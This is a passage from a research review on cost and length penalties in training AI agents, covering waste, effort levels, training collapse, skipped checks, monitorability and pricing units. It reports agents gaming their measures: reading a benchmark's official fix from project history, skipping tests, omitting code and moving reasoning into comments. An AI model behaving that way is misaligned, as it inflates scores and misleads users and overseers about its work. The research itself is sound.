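In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to separate strict waste from detours. Strict waste includes text that repeats what is already in the context, calls that fetch unchanged information again, and padding such as long greetings. A detour is exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but proved unnecessary, and they don't treat it as directly removable.

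They then tested whether the strict waste could be removed. They took rollouts from Kimi K3, whose reasoning is fully visible, deleted the marked passages up to a certain point, and let the agent continue from there. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use with shorter rollouts.

| Benchmark | Point of deletion | Share of the model's earlier text deleted | Tasks solved |
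|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | a quarter of the way through | 19.8% | 81.7% → 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | halfway | 14.2% | 86.0% → 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | three quarters | 15.9% | 91.3% → 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | after turn 1 | 47.5% | 75.3% → 65.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | after turn 2 | 40.8% | 74.2% → 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | after turn 3 | 32.0% | 71.8% → 73.2% |

In five of the six cases, the deletions did no measurable harm. In the remaining case, nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went from unsolved to solved, which is unlikely to be chance. The agent's first turn may contain a plan that later turns rely on, even if it looks like a restatement of the task.

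Zeng and colleagues also compared the agent's next action with and without the marked passages, sampling 16 continuations each way. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of action shifted significantly in 3.0% of turns, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at their threshold. On MCP-Atlas, it shifted in 10.5%. Deleting all the earlier reasoning changed the action in 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas.

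This is better evidence than a judge's opinion, but it shows only that later turns seldom needed the deleted passages. The agent had already written them and may have used them to choose its action in the same turn, so the experiment doesn't prove that the agent would have acted as well without writing them.

Stopping at the right moment can also be harder than it looks in hindsight. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined the 72 mistakes that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model made on the 500 problems of MATH-500. In 19 of them, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Stopping at the right answer each time would have raised its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. But reconsidering answers presumably also corrects some wrong ones, and the model can't distinguish the two cases as it works.

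### Longer reasoning after reinforcement learning

In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the Olmo 3 model trained only by imitation with versions also trained by reinforcement learning, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with changed numbers, changed wording or added irrelevant details, the versions with reinforcement learning wrote more tokens at both sizes but were only modestly more accurate. Shim and colleagues attribute this to a reward that credits correct answers and doesn't penalize length.

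Their main results include another, less one-sided comparison. DeepScaleR is the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from the *ThinkPrune* experiments after further reinforcement learning. The table compares the model before and after that training, showing its average number of tokens and how often at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Test | Tokens per answer | Solved in three attempts |
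|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 590 → 1,358 | 79.4% → 85.4% |
| Minerva (university science) | 4,782 → 4,130 | 48.5% → 55.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 8,634 → 5,215 | 58.8% → 62.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 14,195 → 8,473 | 46.0% → 58.0% |

Reinforcement learning for correct answers can lengthen reasoning on one set of problems and shorten it on another. On the school problems in GSM-Plus, training more than doubled the length of answers, adding 768 tokens, and accuracy rose six points, so the extra tokens weren't simply waste. On AIME, answers became 40% shorter and accuracy also rose. The shorter answers on tests other than GSM-Plus may partly reflect the cap on length during training, which DeepScaleR raised in stages.

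### When reasoning replaces action

An agent can also reason too much in a way that has little to do with how many tokens it uses. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent may keep planning without acting, issue several dependent commands without waiting for the first result, or stop because it predicts that its repair works.

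One study ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score 3,908 rollouts for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10. Claude wasn't told whether each repair had succeeded, so the outcome couldn't directly bias its scores. Among reasoning models, each additional point in a model's average score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. This comparison between models doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because a weak model may both plan badly and write bad repairs.

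Within a single model, OpenAI's o1, more reasoning tokens went with slightly less overthinking and more success, which suggests that tokens should not be penalized. At low effort, o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.77 and solved 21.0% of the tasks for $400. At high effort, it had an average score of 2.43 and solved 29.1% for $1,400.

At low effort, each percentage point of success cost about $19. High effort added 8.1 points for another $1,000, or about $123 per point, six and a half times as much. A user who looked only at the average cost at high effort, $48 per point, would underestimate the cost of those additional points.

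Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of tasks for $800, and three attempts solved 30.3% for $1,200. These costs are multiples of $400, so they leave out the scoring model. Using o1's built-in format for tool calls helped much more, raising the score from 29.1% to 47.7% at high effort, though on a different benchmark the same change raised it only from 36% to 41%.

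### Success and cost at different effort levels

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared high reasoning effort with low effort or no reasoning for four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, across benchmarks and harnesses. Higher effort didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This count treats a one-task difference the same as a large one, and the models are at least a year old, but the result is a reason not to assume that more effort always improves accuracy.

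In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, higher effort raised success for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The benchmark measures tokens written per solved task, including those from failed attempts. In its basic version, Gemini's figure stayed between 1,580 and 1,686 at every effort level, so the extra successes made up for the extra reasoning. In a version called "drift", Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652).

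*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two coding agents on modelling tasks and found smaller benefits from higher effort, which clearly increased resource use but improved performance on only some measures. The choice of agent mattered more for cost. OpenAI's Codex cost a median of $0.60 per run and Anthropic's Claude Code $4.19, with comparable quality on the main measure.

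The most detailed comparison is in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models at each of their effort levels on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (working through a command line) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software). Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but the gain could disappear near the top level. On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at "high" and 73 at "xhigh", the next level up. At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved.

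Each agent attempted each task once per level, so a difference of three could easily be luck. In a separate test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance. The result is good evidence that the curve had flattened for this model, but weak evidence that it had begun to fall.

Waste was measured by comparing cost across effort levels on the tasks that a model solved at every level, because extra effort can't have led to any more successes there.

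| Model | Benchmark | Cost at xhigh, relative to low |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench | 2.51 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Terminal-Bench | 3.04 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Bench Pro | 4.54 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-Bench Pro | 5.34 times |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. It responded 28.4 times instead of 14.7, and because it re-read a growing context each time, the input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60. The agents didn't stop early when a task was easy.

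Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as it did at low effort, and it made 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4.

The original version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the project's history in place, and the history can contain the official repair. Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the benchmark improvement from extra work may therefore come from finding the official repair more often, and a task-success reward based on the same tests would reinforce that behavior.

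The agents also checked their own work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Extra checks have the fewest errors to catch on tasks that the agent passes either way, so the same hindsight problem makes these tasks a poor test of whether extra checks are useful.

### Why averages mislead

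Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and an agent can attempt them all at either of two effort levels.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each easy task | 4 calls, 95% success | 10 calls, 95% success |
| Each hard task | 10 calls, 30% success | 40 calls, 60% success |
| All 100 tasks | 520 calls, 82 successes | 1,600 calls, 88 successes |

High effort uses 1,080 more calls than low effort and gets six more successes, or 180 extra calls per extra success. A user willing to make up to 150 calls for each extra success would choose low effort. But 480 of the extra calls are made on easy tasks, where they produce no extra successes. The other 600 are made on hard tasks and produce all six extra successes, at 100 calls each, which the same user would accept. Using low effort on the easy tasks and high effort on the hard ones would give 88 successes with 1,120 calls.

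The mix of tasks also changes how harmful cutting effort appears. Switching from high to low effort loses six successes on this benchmark, 24 on a benchmark with 20 easy and 80 hard tasks, and none on one with only easy tasks. Researchers could run all three tests correctly and still disagree about whether extra work is wasteful.

A penalty for extra work doesn't have to reduce the work on easy and hard tasks equally. With a penalty of 1/150 per call, an agent that could tell the two apart would get the highest average reward by making 4 calls on an easy task and 40 on a hard one. However, it is difficult to tell which kind a task is before doing the work.

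Shim and colleagues' results on MATH-500, whose problems are graded from 1 to 5, show the same pattern in real models. They compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which answers briefly, and the distilled model, which reasons at length.

| Difficulty | Brief answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0%, 346 tokens | 92.1%, 1,199 tokens |
| 2 | 90.2%, 422 tokens | 91.8%, 1,724 tokens |
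| 3 | 87.8%, 499 tokens | 85.7%, 2,530 tokens |
| 4 | 71.2%, 644 tokens | 79.4%, 4,006 tokens |
| 5 | 51.8%, 774 tokens | 71.0%, 6,830 tokens |

The model with longer reasoning was about as accurate as the other on the first three levels and 19 points more accurate on the hardest. The models were also trained differently, so reasoning length may not account for the whole gap.

Cutting the long-reasoning model's token use had similarly uneven effects. AdaptThink, a method that teaches a model when to skip reasoning, removed 57% of the tokens at level 1 while accuracy rose by 2.3 points. At level 5 it removed 63%, and accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Shim and colleagues call this loss on hard problems an "efficiency tax".

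When2Think gives correct answers a small bonus for brevity, which is larger for problems the original model solved more often. With the paper's settings, halving the usual length of an answer adds about 0.012 to the reward on a problem the model always solved, but only 0.002 on one it solved a tenth of the time. The trained model wrote 48% fewer tokens on the easiest problems (level 1) and 33% fewer on the hardest (level 5), where accuracy fell by 0.3 points. It still saved more tokens per problem on the hardest ones (2,276 against 580), so answers to hard problems also contain waste, though it is more mixed up with reasoning the model needs.

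Some of the largest savings for agents come from tasks that they fail however long they work. On GAIA, more than half of the calls that CARE-PO's low setting saved came from attempts that hit the call cap. But cutting calls can work poorly on easy tasks that involve little waste, as CARE-PO's losses on short questions showed.

Sun and colleagues tested starting each task at the lowest effort level and moving up only after a check showed that the attempt had failed. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. However, the method had the advantage of several attempts at each hard task and, like routing, it depends on recognising failure. The models could not reliably choose the right level from the task description alone.

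## What cost penalties can damage, and the remedies

A cost penalty can do harm even when much of an agent's work is waste. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and giving up or skipping a check is often an easier way to raise it than working out which calls were unnecessary.

### When the cheapest failure wins

The worst outcome is that training collapses, for example into an agent that never calls a tool. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task four times, with 0, 4, 20 and 40 tool calls, and the reward subtracts 0.01 for each call. The table gives the rewards and GRPO advantages when all four attempts fail and when only the attempt with 40 calls succeeds.

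| Tool calls | Reward, all fail | Advantage, all fail | Reward, longest succeeds | Advantage, longest succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.02 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.76 | −0.04 | −0.43 |
| 20 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.95 |
| 40 | −0.40 | −1.52 | 0.60 | +1.68 |

If all four attempts in a group fail, training most strongly reinforces the one that did nothing. One success reverses this, but an agent that solves the task one time in ten will fail all four attempts in 66% of groups. Each of those groups makes the agent more likely to quit, so successes become even rarer.

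When every attempt in a group fails, lowering the weight of the cost penalty doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the weight. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. Giving every failure a reward of 0 avoids the problem, because the advantages in a group of failures are then all zero.

A penalty that is too high can also make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On those figures, the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 even though the model got fewer answers right, so the penalty was far too high for anyone who wanted correct answers.

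### Why wrong answers are risky to penalise

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared length rewards by training one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics for up to 1,200 steps. They counted a run as collapsed if its reasoning became very short (under 500 tokens on MATH-500, for example) and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer.

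| Length term in the reward | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every answer, right or wrong | 86.8%, 3,279 tokens | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first seed | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second seed | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| The same bonus, plus a very small length term on wrong answers | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |

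All eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed. Of the six that applied the term only to correct answers or used a fixed threshold, one collapsed. The damage came late. At step 400, the plain penalty in the first row still looked successful, with 41% fewer tokens and accuracy only two points lower.

Lee and colleagues' explanation resembles the four-attempt example. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a short wrong answer scores slightly better than a long one, which adds a small, steady push toward brevity. When every answer is wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and GRPO's division gives even a trivial difference full weight. Such groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, 44% of its groups of sixteen answers contain no correct one.

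Lee and colleagues also say that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge. This can't be right. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies trivial differences, but it keeps every advantage in a group of sixteen below 4.

Lee and colleagues' evidence that even a tiny length term on wrong answers causes collapse is also weaker than it looks. The run with the tiny term followed almost the same path as the second seed of the correct-only reward, which had no length term on wrong answers. At step 800, the two had accuracies of 65.4% and 67.8%, with about 1,000 tokens each. The paper reports only one run for each size of the term, so an unlucky seed could explain the result. The printed formula for these runs also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what they assume in their explanation. The plain penalty on every answer has the expected sign, so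 its results are clearer evidence.

The usual remedy is to apply length penalties only to correct answers, as Arora and Zanette do. Yuan, Xie and colleagues do the same in *Shorten After You're Right*, partly to protect exploration. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so if a penalty makes them short early in training, the model stops producing longer attempts that might have succeeded. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also suggests that length penalties may hinder a model from learning to reason.

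The second seed shows that this remedy isn't always enough, because a bonus for short correct answers can still push a model to compress its reasoning until it starts to fail. Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, therefore adjusts the bonus during training. The bonus starts small and grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy falls by two points or more over 100 steps, the bonus shrinks by 5% at a time. ACOER also measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers instead of a fixed maximum.

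With ACOER, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, a saving of 62%. But its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a drop that isn't visible in the overall average. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size, and computing costs limited them to few seeds.

Another possible remedy is to change the algorithm. *DLER* attributes the accuracy lost under a simple length cap to poor optimisation, not to the simplicity of the penalty. Lee and colleagues kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation in all their runs, so they can't say whether removing it would have prevented the collapses. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Feron and a co-author left out the division and applied the length penalty only to correct answers. They cut the output of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 15% of its original length and saw no collapse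 during training, though they couldn't shorten it further without reducing the model's ability.

### EAPO and attempts without tools

Giving failed attempts no reward doesn't fully prevent tool avoidance either. OTC-PO multiplies correctness by a factor for tool use, so failed attempts earn nothing, yet the agent that Ye and colleagues trained with it almost stopped calling tools. Their own method, CARE-PO, guards against this partly by adding a known successful attempt to every group.

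In ordinary training, an agent with tools rarely tries to do without them, so the algorithm has little evidence about whether the tools were necessary. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with efficient agentic policy optimization (EAPO), which tells the agent not to use tools in at least two of every sixteen attempts and blocks any calls it tries to make.

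If these attempts succeed, the fewest calls in any correct attempt is zero, and every call in the other attempts counts as extra. If they fail, they earn nothing, and training favours the attempts that succeeded with tools. EAPO multiplies each attempt's reward by

factor = d + (1 − d) × exp(−extra calls)

where d is the share of the sixteen attempts that failed. Take a correct attempt with two extra calls. On a question that 14 of the 16 attempts solved, it keeps only 24% of its reward. On a question that two attempts solved, it keeps 89%. The penalty is also weak at the start of training, when the agent still fails most questions.

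Chen and colleagues tested EAPO on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks of mathematics and multi-step factual questions. Models trained with EAPO made 18%, 18% and 25% fewer tool calls than those trained with GRPO, and their average scores were 10%, 7% and 10% higher in relative terms. For the 7-billion-parameter model, switching from GRPO to EAPO raised the average score from 54.2 to 58.2 and cut calls per question from 1.81 to 1.48.

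All of that model's savings came from searching less on factual questions, where its calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. In mathematics, calls rose slightly from 0.96 to 0.99 per question. The original model solves 90.2% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K without tools, but the EAPO version still used the calculator about once per problem.

The penalty did seem to reduce wasteful searching. Without it, the model made 3.49 calls per question on HotpotQA instead of 1.99, and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. But some of EAPO's gains come from a feature unrelated to cost, which gives extra weight to uncertain tokens in correct answers and confident tokens in wrong ones. Removing it lowered accuracy on one mathematics benchmark from 90.0% to 86.6%. Chen and colleagues didn't run a test that removed only the tool-free attempts. Their questions also needed only a few calls each,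 so the results are weak evidence about repairs that take sixty calls.

### Effort that moves out of the count

A penalty can reduce the quantity it measures without reducing the work. When the budget limited turns, Lamb and colleagues' agents packed more calls into each one. This helps users if turns take most of the time, but much less if the main cost is a fee for each call. A limit on turns also doesn't restrict how much text each call returns, and *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) notes that test logs can take up much of the context.

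Composer 2 began to leave reasoning in code comments, which may be another case of effort moving to where it is penalized less. Cursor also saw the model come to use only the terminal. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't attribute either behavior to the length penalty. Using the terminal could save calls, because one command can search several files and edit them. But a model might also use the terminal because it can do almost anything there. Training the same model with and without the penalty, then comparing the comments and tool choices, would show whether the penalty was responsible.

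Cursor sometimes adds rewards to discourage such habits, but this works only for habits that someone notices, and each new reward may have its own side effects.

Reducing one kind of resource use doesn't necessarily increase another. Chen and colleagues checked whether EAPO's reduction in calls led to longer reasoning, and found that it also used fewer tokens than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also found shorter responses alongside fewer calls. A developer can easily check for such increases by recording tokens, calls, turns and time for every rollout, even if the reward includes only one of them.

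### Skipped tests and unasked questions

A cost penalty can train an agent to stop checking its own work, because most checks find nothing. Suppose an agent uses four calls for a final round of tests, which catches a defect in 10 of every 100 repairs. The tests that decide the reward would detect only 3 of those 10 defects. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the final round lowers the reward by 0.04 and raises it by an average of 0.03, so training favours skipping the round. The measured success rate then falls by 3 points, while 10 more repairs in every 100 contain a defect.

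A benchmark with the same gaps as the training tests can't reveal the other seven. Little or no drop in measured success is therefore poor evidence that an economical agent still checks its work. Han and colleagues' ride bookings suggest that such gaps exist, because annotators valued some extra checks even though the success check scored rollouts with and without them the same.

There is little evidence on whether cost penalties make agents skip tests, checks or clarifying questions. Studies that train agents with cost terms usually report success rates and the number of calls, not how often the agents tested their work. The closest evidence comes from small models on non-agent tasks and from external rules that stop an agent.

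Feron and a co-author trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems briefly, then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model was right 94% of the time because it went through the text word by word. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had looked at whole paragraphs and found no mistakes. Telling it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check. Each figure comes from about 100 attempts. Because the comparison is with the original model, some of the change could come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the penalty.

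They also asked a more heavily penalised version to move one method out of a Python class and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, it often stopped partway and left out later methods that it only had to copy. When they reordered the code so that a later method needed a change, performance recovered completely. The model was therefore skipping only code it had to copy, but a user who asked for a complete file would still have to repair it. A second model that read the reasoning couldn't detect the decision to leave code out.

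*Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested rules that stop a coding agent after its checks pass. When a passing script written by the agent itself counted as a check, two of these rules lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success rate by 8.7 and 5.7 points, so some of the work it did after first appearing to succeed was useful. Another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, ran a recognisable test command in only 33 of 230 attempts. A lack of testing therefore doesn't by itself show that a cost penalty caused it. A fair test would compare the agent with the same agent trained without the penalty.

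Checks within a model's reasoning appear easier to cut. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), many of them are repeated and often trivial. *Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning* describes a reward that penalises everything a model writes after its first correct answer, where much of the rechecking happens. Together with other training steps, this reward shortened responses by 28% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Qwen3-32B, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.5 points respectively.

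Written advice about cost can also discourage agents from running tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) advises coding agents not to repeat tests if the code hasn't changed, which is usually safe. It also lets them skip repeat tests when reading the code seems sufficient. An agent that does this saves a call by relying on its own judgement that its repair works. Cuadron and colleagues list this reliance as a form of overthinking.

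The effect of a token penalty on clarifying questions depends on what the user left out. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when the goal of a task is unclear, providing the missing information would raise success by 15.3 points but also increase token use, because the agent could then do work it had left unfinished. When the context is unclear, providing the missing information would raise success by 8.1 points and reduce token use. A token penalty would therefore discourage questions about the goal and encourage questions about the context.

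An agent that asks good questions can also use fewer tokens. In a human study, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that an assistant trained to clarify requests produced results closer to the intended reference and used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, after adjusting for the number of questions. *LHAW* (2026) describes an experiment that varies how costly an agent believes a question to be. This can show how agents respond to a cost they know about, but not whether training with a penalty gives them a lasting habit of not asking.

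One remedy is to reward checking directly. Poolside penalises its Laguna agents for stopping too early. The scoring guide in *The Verification Horizon* has separate 0-to-4 scales for efficient tool use and active verification, so an agent that saves calls by skipping tests gains on one scale and loses on the other. A developer could also exempt test runs from the penalty, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid pointless ones. Better success checks address the cause more directly. In the example above, if the training tests detected all ten defects, the final round would add 0.10 to the reward and incur a penalty of only 0.04, so the agent would learn to keep that round.

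### Can people follow shorter reasoning?

People read a model's reasoning to find mistakes, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. A length penalty could make the reasoning easier to check by removing repetition, or harder to check by removing steps that a reader needs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence for both effects.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) and *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference paper on the same research, both report that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But thinking longer on a task is different from training without a length penalty. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) varied the response length allowed during training and found that longer responses made models harder to monitor in most subjects.

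Feron and a co-author tested whether models' reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Models trained with stronger length penalties were more likely to include a statement in their reasoning that they were relying on the hint. Arora and Zanette had found the opposite, but they counted any mention of the hint, even if it was followed by a statement that the model should think for itself. Both results come from small models, and reasoning that openly mentions relying on a hint can still be hard to follow.

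Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long, repetitive reasoning overwhelming, but they also lost track when it jumped abruptly between steps. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and changes of direction against a piece of reasoning, but also tests whether a weaker model can continue from part of it. A penalty that removed necessary steps could improve the score for length while making the reasoning harder for the weaker model to continue.

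A length penalty can also change a model's grammar. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. With a length penalty, the model learned to drop optional words such as "that", including in some phrases it wasn't trained on. People often keep these words where the next part of the sentence is hard to predict. But the effect rarely spread to unrelated constructions, and the researchers didn't test whether readers found the sentences harder to understand.

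Clark and colleagues studied finished sentences, not reasoning, so their results matter most for the messages an agent sends its user. They found that the change was more gradual when training also penalised the model for drifting from its original way of writing. A developer could go further by excluding the final message from the length penalty, though Cursor's formula includes it.

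## Which costs to count, and who bears them

A reward term that penalizes resource use can target the wrong resource, even if it does no harm otherwise. Of two runs that complete the same task, one may use fewer tokens while the other costs less or finishes sooner. The person waiting for the result is also often not the person paying for it.

### Tokens and money

Suppose one agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 5,000, while another reads 100,000 and writes 50,000. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The table leaves out a small extra charge for storing text in the cache.

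| | Mostly reads | Mostly writes |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 405,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost with nothing cached | $0.85 | $0.70 |
| Cost with 90% of the reading cached | $0.20 | $0.54 |

The agent that uses more tokens costs more without a cache and less with one. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves more generally that changing the ratio of input to output prices can change which of two tasks costs less.

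*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of a real coding agent at Kimi K3's list prices and low effort:

| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

A reward that penalized every token equally would mostly penalize cached text, which makes up about a quarter of the bill. The tokens an agent writes are only 3.6% of the total but account for more than half of the bill, so a length penalty on them can save users more money than token counts suggest.

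### Prefill Token Equivalents

List prices also include profit margins and discounts, which can change suddenly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hardware-based unit, Prefill Token Equivalents (PTE), that puts reasoning and tool use on one scale.

A model processes text in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads its input many tokens at a time, and its speed depends on how fast the chip computes. In the second, called decoding, it writes one token at a time. For each new token, it has to load stored data about all the earlier text from memory, so writing gets slower as the context grows. PTE measures both phases in units of the cost of reading one token:

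PTE = sum over turns of (tokens read + γ × context length × tokens written)

The constant γ depends on the model and the chip. Qwen3-32B, for example, stores about 164,000 bytes for each token of context. In the time an Nvidia H100 chip takes to load those bytes, it could do about 124 million computations. Reading one new token takes about 62 billion computations, so γ is 124 million divided by 62 billion, or 0.002. At that value, writing a token takes as much chip time as reading 20 tokens when the context holds 10,000 tokens, and as much as reading 100 when it holds 50,000.

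In the earlier example of ten searches that return 2,000 tokens each, the agent writes 1,300 tokens either way. With γ at 0.002, and leaving out the instructions and the agent's own earlier text, the costs are:

| | One search at a time | Ten searches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading | 110,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of writing | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| PTE | 140,000 | 32,000 |
| PTE if the cache survives | 50,000 | 32,000 |

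The formula assumes that the server discards the cached data whenever the agent pauses for a tool, so the model has to read everything again. That can happen on a busy server, but in the Kimi K3 breakdown, 93% of the input came from the cache. If the server keeps the cache, running searches one at a time costs about 1.6 times as much as running them all at once, instead of 4.4 times.

To test the unit, Su and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 256 requests at once and compared PTE with the time the model spent generating. PTE had a correlation of 0.93 with that time, while the number of tokens written had a correlation of −0.38. They give a sample size of 100, but the p-value for the second correlation fits about 11 data points, so they probably compared averages for successive steps instead of separate runs. They also excluded the time tools took to run. If an agent runs software tests for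 ten minutes, only the text they return adds to PTE, so PTE is a better measure of the load on the provider's machines than of the user's wait.

PTE is also less suitable for comparing different models, because its unit is the computation a model uses to read one token, which varies between models. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters to read a token and GPT-OSS-120B uses 5.1 billion, so one unit represents about 4.3 times as much computation for Qwen3. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS averaged 18,306 PTE and the thinking version of Qwen3 averaged 8,406, but Qwen3 used about twice as much computation. This problem doesn't arise when a training reward compares rollouts from one model, though Su and colleagues use PTE only for evaluation.

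### Four patterns of waste

Su and colleagues found four patterns that raised PTE. They measured each one by comparing runs with and without it, using a model and benchmark where it was especially clear.

| Pattern | Model and benchmark | Share of runs | Cost compared with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the answer first, then checking it with a tool | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
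| Using more than one kind of tool | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, WebInstruct-Verified | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Using an unfamiliar tool badly, such as forgetting to print a result | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
| Writing malformed tool calls | Tongyi-DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100% | no runs to compare |

The last two patterns are clearly waste. Tongyi-DeepResearch's calls failed when the search tool had a different name than in training, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, was 4.8%.

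The first two are less clear. The instructions for WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from many subjects, told models to use two kinds of tool on complex problems, first gathering data from the web and then computing with Python. They also told models to verify all calculations with Python. If the instructions for the mathematics questions were similar, the agents that checked their answers were doing as they were told. Runs with several tools may also have cost more because their questions were harder.

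Wrong answers tended to have a higher PTE than right ones, even on problems of similar difficulty. But after a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the correlation between PTE and accuracy was only −0.04, so PTE is a very weak predictor of whether a particular run will succeed.

*The Cost of Context* (2026) found that, with well-optimised software, models use negligible energy to read text compared with writing it, even with more than 100,000 tokens of context. When measured in PTE, however, reading makes up most of the total for the ten searches made one at a time. A developer who wants to save energy would therefore penalise writing more heavily than one who wants to free up busy servers.

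### Why parallel agents can use more tokens

Agents that split a job to shorten the wait may each have to find the same background information. Suppose a job has three parts that take five calls each, and every part depends on background that takes ten calls to find. One agent makes 10 + 15 = 25 calls in sequence. Three agents working in parallel make 15 calls each, or 45 in all, but the user waits only as long as 15 calls take, which is 40% less. If each call returns 2,000 tokens, and each agent rereads all its results so far after every call with nothing cached, the single agent reads 650,000 result tokens and the three agents read 720,000 in total, about 11% more.

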